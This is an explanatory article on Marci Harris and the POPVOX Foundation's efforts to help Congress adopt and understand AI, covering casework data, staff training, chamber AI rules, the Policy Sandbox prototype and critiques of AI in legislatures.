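In 2019, Harris wanted better connections between each office and the agencies, which would speed up individual cases. CaseCompass focuses instead on combining cases across offices, which could help Congress fix the cause of a problem. The House can start on this without waiting for the executive branch, but someone has to strip medical, immigration and financial details from case files before sharing them, and offices must agree on common categories. People who ask Congress for help are also not a random sample of those with problems,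 so the totals would work better as an early warning than as a measure of an agency's performance.

The Foundation took a similar approach with federal employees in 2025, when thousands of career civil servants left the government. For a project called Departure Dialogues, it worked with four partner organizations to gather dozens of accounts from them about what worked in their agencies and what didn't. An AI tool sorted the responses into three interactive reports that linked general themes to the quotations behind them. In *Keeping Pace*, a Foundation newsletter, Wilson calls the project a proof of concept for cheap, large-scale research by congressional committees. A few dozen volunteers can't represent the thousands who left, but a committee could use their accounts to decide what to ask an agency. The Foundation has also helped run Internapalooza, an event for congressional interns.

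### Who runs the Foundation?

The Foundation changed managing directors in the spring of 2026. Meeker still held the job when she testified on 17 March, according to her published biography (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Aubrey Wilson Biography* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) listed Wilson that day as Director of Government Innovation and Global Initiatives. Wilson signed the first issue of Keeping Pace as managing director soon after 24 April, the date of the latest event it covers. Torres introduced her as managing director on 28 May in *Congressional Use of Artificial Intelligence (with Aubrey Wilson)* (2026).

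Wilson worked on the modernization effort as deputy staff director of the Committee on House Administration, where she oversaw the first session of the subcommittee that succeeded the Select Committee.

Harris's position is less clear. POPVOX's newest About page still calls her the Foundation's executive director, but her 2026–27 Ash Center biography says only that she co-founded it. Most likely, Harris remains executive director and Wilson manages the staff and programs, since the Foundation had the same arrangement when Meeker was managing director. A short fellowship biography could easily leave out a title. It is also possible that Harris has stepped back and the company hasn't updated its website.

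The answer matters because Harris is also chief executive of the company. POPVOX describes the two as "Separate organizations. One mission," and Wilson promises readers of the Foundation's newsletter "no vendor bias" and no sales pitches. Casework will test that separation because Meeker, who built the Foundation's casework program and still advises Congress on the subject, now works for the company.

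## Preparing legislatures for AI

Most of Harris's work on AI starts from the pacing problem, the idea that technology changes faster than law and institutions do, so the gap between them keeps widening. In the 2025 interview, she credited the term to "a professor at ASU" (Arizona State University). That professor is Gary Marchant, who edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (Harris and Wilson, 2024) credits all three.

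The 2011 book is about how slowly society's legal and ethical oversight responds to new technology, which Harris calls the external pacing problem. She added an internal one, which is how slowly a legislature adopts technology for its own work. The plural in the title of her August 2019 essay, "Congress vs. the 'Pacing Problem[s],'" suggests she already had both in mind. In the FEDtalk interview, from about January 2024, she said other people were working on the external problem, while she focused on the internal one.

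Using AI and regulating it are connected, since a staffer who has never used a chatbot will struggle to question a company that sells one. But a legislature could become very good at using AI and still fail to regulate it.

Harris and Wilson illustrate the widening gap with two diverging curves, which do not plot measured data. The modernization effort itself is a better illustration. Harris noted in FedScoop that the Select Committee's 202 recommendations included only one passing mention of AI. The committee released its final report on 15 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

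### The lesson of healthcare.gov

Harris traces some of this thinking to healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying insurance under the Affordable Care Act, which barely worked when it opened in October 2013. She had left Congress more than three years earlier. She told Rewiring the American Edge that the failed launch was a "massive aha moment," when she saw how much the wording of a law affects the people who have to carry it out.

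Harris didn't name a provision that caused the trouble, and the law's wording can't have been the only reason for it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, blamed poor planning and weak oversight of contractors. Still, few people who write laws have to build the systems those laws require.

Harris now works on this with Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America and wrote *Recoding America*. They want better "feedback loops" between engineers and Congress. For example, if the law requires a benefits website to work in a way that doesn't meet the public's needs, engineers should be able to tell Congress, which could then change the law. Harris also wants technologists on the staff of the committees that write the laws for federal programs and oversee those programs, perhaps first as fellows or on loan from elsewhere in government.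 One committee often oversees a program while another oversees its technology.

### Early advice on AI

On 8 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023) sorted the work of a congressional office into jobs that AI could and couldn't yet do. Harris wrote it with Schuman and Zach Graves, who ran Lincoln Network, a right-of-center technology policy group. The three thought AI could draft speeches, press releases and replies to constituents, and summarize hearing transcripts and bulk mail.

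They advised against relying on AI to write bills, because replacing "shall" with "may" changes what an agency has to do. Congress could build a special drafting tool, which might help an office waiting for the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, but they thought it would be expensive and might never be accurate enough.

The authors didn't entirely agree about using AI to draft bills. Hendrix (2023) interviewed two of them the next month for *Of Legislators and Large Language Models*, and Graves said that he and Harris were skeptical, while Schuman was "a little more favorable." Harris did see a use for it in "message bills," which members introduce to make a point and don't expect to pass. AI could draft those, and the House could mark them as not yet reviewed by Legislative Counsel, leaving its lawyers more time for bills with a real chance of a vote. The idea is clever, though it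 might also encourage members to introduce more message bills.

The 2023 article also warned about AI in the hands of lobbyists and foreign governments. Someone could clone a donor's voice and call a senator before a vote, or invent a crowd of convincing constituents. Harris told Hendrix she was "not terribly worried" about automated advocacy, especially if congressional offices improved their own tools. If letters became so easy to generate that they meant little, she thought, members might go back to meeting people in person. In a later essay for the Brennan Center for Justice, Harris and her co-authors wrote that the era of AI-powered lobbying had arrived.

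In April 2023 the Foundation gave Congress a timetable that began with small experiments and ended, two to five years later, with new ways of making law and dealing with constituents. The House's Chief Administrative Officer started an AI working group that month, with 40 ChatGPT licenses for offices to try. Harris and Wilson write that the House arrived at a similar approach independently.

Their January 2024 report was for legislators and staff without a technical background. It covers how legislatures use AI and deliberately leaves out how they should regulate it. They describe four options, each giving a legislature more control at a higher cost:

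- use the AI features in office software it already has;
- let staff use public chatbots, but only with information that isn't sensitive;
- build its own tool on a company's model, as GAO did with Project Galileo, which draws on GAO's own data;
- maintain its own model, which they thought too expensive for now.

Their best examples from abroad are narrow uses of AI whose results a person can check against the original. The Italian Senate uses software to group amendments with similar wording so that senators can vote on them together, and staff check the groups before the vote. Estonia's parliament transcribes its meetings automatically, with an error rate of about five percent, and editors correct the transcripts of full sittings before publication.

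The case for broader use was weaker. Harris and Wilson cited an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants using AI finished 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster, and suggested that legislative staff might see similar benefits. But in the same experiment, consultants who used AI did worse on a task that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities, and staffers can't easily tell in advance which tasks are like that.

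### Training staff and working abroad

The Foundation turned this advice into training. In *Fall in Love with AI*, an exercise from the Foundation for American Innovation and the POPVOX Foundation, a staffer has just received the final text of a fictional bill, the Try AI in Government Act. She must use ChatGPT to draft a letter asking other members to cosponsor it, while remembering that the text isn't public yet. The POPVOX Foundation's *Generative AI Use Policy* is a template that offices can fill in with their own rules. POPVOX also offers StaffLink, a chatbot that answers junior staffers' questions about their jobs. It draws its answers from a set of guides, which makes it less likely to make them up.

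Training reaches one office at a time, and every office works differently. Wilson argues in the Foundation's newsletter that the gaps in AI training are a structural problem, and the Foundation has proposed a permanent Congressional Capacity and Technology Office. In March, Wilson (2026) also urged House appropriators to support a smaller step, a $650,000 fund for eight support offices to experiment with AI. The Congressional Budget Office would get $250,000, the Congressional Research Service $100,000, and Legislative Counsel and five others $50,000 each. In each office, staff who know the subject, rather than technical staff, would compare at least two products. The design is sensible, although $50,000 won't pay for a very long trial.

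The Foundation has worked with legislatures abroad since 2023. That September it joined the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, in giving evidence to a House of Commons committee on lobbying. They warned that 2022 might be the last year in which anyone could be certain that a new text was written by a person. POPVOX Foundation has since trained and briefed policymakers in several countries. It cites a finding that 82 percent of parliaments credit learning from other parliaments with helping them innovate, which supports the case for exchanges in general but doesn't show what any parliament changed after the Foundation's training.

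### What the House and Senate allow

In June 2023 the House told offices to use only the paid version of ChatGPT. In December the Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft Copilot with safety controls. Both chambers limited these tools to research and experiments and warned staff not to enter nonpublic information. The Committee on House Administration's *AI Flash Reports* (2023) collect the House's regular reports on its progress, which began in September 2023.

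The current rules are on internal House and Senate pages, and individual offices can add their own. Wilson wrote in the spring of 2026 that neither chamber had formally approved AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task without a person directing each step. Lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using them. This is a fairly clear example of the internal pacing problem, though Congress has good reason to be careful about letting software act on a member's behalf.

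Some staff build their own AI tools rather than wait for Congress. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes how Zachary Florman, a House communications director with no coding background, used a personal Gemini subscription to build a bot that tracks the House floor schedule.

### Policy Sandbox

In July 2025 Harris described a prototype called Policy Sandbox, which helps a congressional staffer turn an idea into a proposal. If a staffer wants to help small farms survive droughts, for example, the tool prompts her for her boss's background, committee assignments and any past statements on the subject, and for how she wants the policy to work in practice. The committee assignments matter because a grant program would probably go through the Agriculture Committee, while a tax credit would go through Ways and Means.

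Policy Sandbox uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a collection of reports from the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, then gives the relevant passages to a language model to use in its answer. This makes invented facts less likely, but the search can miss the right report, and the model can misread the passages it receives.

The result is deliberately a memo rather than a bill. The staffer takes the memo to the lawyers at Legislative Counsel, who write the legislative text. Harris said the office had told her this would help, because staffers sometimes don't really know what they're asking for.

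Later events support her decision to leave out bill text. Harris and Wilson warned in their 2024 report that members and staff were sending Legislative Counsel more AI-written drafts, each of which needed a full review. By August 2026 the office was inundated, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Fixing a bad draft could take longer than writing one from scratch. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI would miss details such as whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

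A future model may well handle that distinction, but someone in the member's office still has to decide which of the four the member wants. According to TaxProf Blog, Ward Hussey, for years the House's chief tax drafter, questioned staff closely about their policy choices before he started drafting. Policy Sandbox moves some of that questioning earlier. It could also make the line longer if hundreds of offices started sending polished memos on ideas they would once have dropped.

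It is unclear whether Policy Sandbox got past the prototype stage. Harris gave no test results in the interview, and the report of Legislative Counsel's approval comes from her account of a conversation.

### Using AI and checking it

Harris thinks lawmakers should "absolutely" use AI, and should try several models to learn where each one is weak or biased. They stay responsible for the result. A member normally reads a speech before giving it, even if an intern wrote it, and Harris would apply the same rule to a speech written by a chatbot.

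Members have followed the first half of this advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Representative Mike Flood, working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. An Alabama Republican compared using a chatbot to talking with an expert, but admitted, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct."

Checking AI's work is harder than Harris's comparison with an intern suggests, because the reviewer has to know enough to notice a mistake. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the argument that AI can weaken human expertise even when it is accurate, because people hand over the thinking and get less practice at it. Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, go further in a draft paper, arguing that the design of AI systems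 is incompatible with civic institutions (Hendrix, 2026, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*).

That seems too sweeping for software that sorts amendments, but it is a worry for an office where junior staff learn about the district and federal programs by answering the mail. Policy Sandbox at least makes the staffer answer questions, but Harris's rule that someone must review the output leaves open how future reviewers will learn enough to do it.

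Harris and Wilson acknowledge that the rules against entering nonpublic information are unenforceable and that staff already break them. They propose giving staff a secure tool inside the institution so that staff have less reason to use a public one.

That still leaves Congress dependent on the companies that make the models. Micah Sifry, a writer on technology and politics, told Hendrix in 2023 that the owners of these tools have "tremendous power to shape what we see and know." Harris and Wilson recommend contracts that protect a legislature's rights to its own data and avoid locking it into one vendor. Harris said Policy Sandbox could switch from OpenAI's model to another. Switching helps with price and reliability but does less to address Sifry's concern, because the next model also comes from a company that has decided how the model should handle controversial questions.

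### Laws with measurable goals

Harris's most ambitious proposal would change how Congress writes laws. New lawmakers would start in a committee room by agreeing on how to tell whether they had achieved what they ran on, such as better health or economic growth. AI would help them compare policy options. The law would then set the measures and let each state choose its own methods, so that "every implementation" became "its own experiment." States would report their data in a standard form, so Congress could see which were doing unusually well or badly and revise the law.

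This discipline would have been useful for the health care bill. But states choose their own methods, so a good result in Tennessee might come from the method or from something else about Tennessee. Agencies can also learn to improve a number without improving anyone's health. Lawmakers who disagree about a goal often pass a bill because its wording is vague enough for both sides.

Harris would also like "civic agents" and "watchdog agents" to help the public oversee government. Her interviewer had suggested that the government publish its data for ordinary people to inspect. Harris replied that "people have lives," and that fewer journalists were left to do it for them. An agent could read every spending record and flag the odd ones. Someone would still have to investigate before accusing anybody, and the shortage of journalists would make that harder too.

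All these ideas assume that Congress would do better if it could. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argues in The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) that AI makes good and bad actors better at pursuing the goals they already had. AI would help a member of Congress who wants attention more than legislation get more attention. In Harris and Wilson's report, the World Bank governance expert Tiago Peixoto gives a similar warning about Taiwan's online consultations. He said technology had made it very easy for governments to ask citizens what they thought, but no easier to respond.

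Harris and her co-authors conceded part of this in 2023, when they wrote that AI tools wouldn't fix the many causes of congressional dysfunction and might make some problems worse. Schuman replied in the FEDtalk interview that Congress keeps changing how it distributes power and needs good staff and tools under any arrangement. That is a fair defense of the Foundation's work. Better tools can help members who want to write a workable law, but they give other members little reason to try.

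### Has Harris warned about catastrophic AI risk?

In these articles, reports and interviews, Harris takes no position on whether AI could escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people. When Hendrix asked her in 2023 about AI's darker side, meaning floods of automated propaganda, she called Graves "the master of the dark worst case scenario" and deferred to him. Her remark that she was not terribly worried was about automated advocacy, not AI in general.

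In December 2023, Harris warned that outsiders using AI could overrun or outmaneuver democratic institutions that failed to understand it. In 2025 she said that if those institutions didn't keep up, people would end up "lobbying tech companies to protect our rights."

### Harvard and *Reconstitution*

Harris is a policy fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for the 2026–27 academic year. Her book *Reconstitution* extends the pacing problem beyond Congress to American government as a whole. A description by the retailer Massive Bookshop calls the present a possible "Third Founding," in which Americans could rethink their system of government as boldly as the founders did. In the book, Harris argues for reinventing institutions instead of restoring them, and holds that democratic legitimacy depends on carrying out policies as well as on ideals.

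It is unclear whether the book has come out. Massive Bookshop gave its publication date as 30 June 2026, and another retailer, The Nile, listed a 320-page hardcover from Ideapress Publishing for 11 August, but the Ash Center still called it forthcoming in August. The subtitle was "A Blueprint for American Governance in an Age of Acceleration" at Massive Bookshop and "A Governing Blueprint for the AI Era" at the Ash Center. The publisher may have postponed the book and changed the subtitle.
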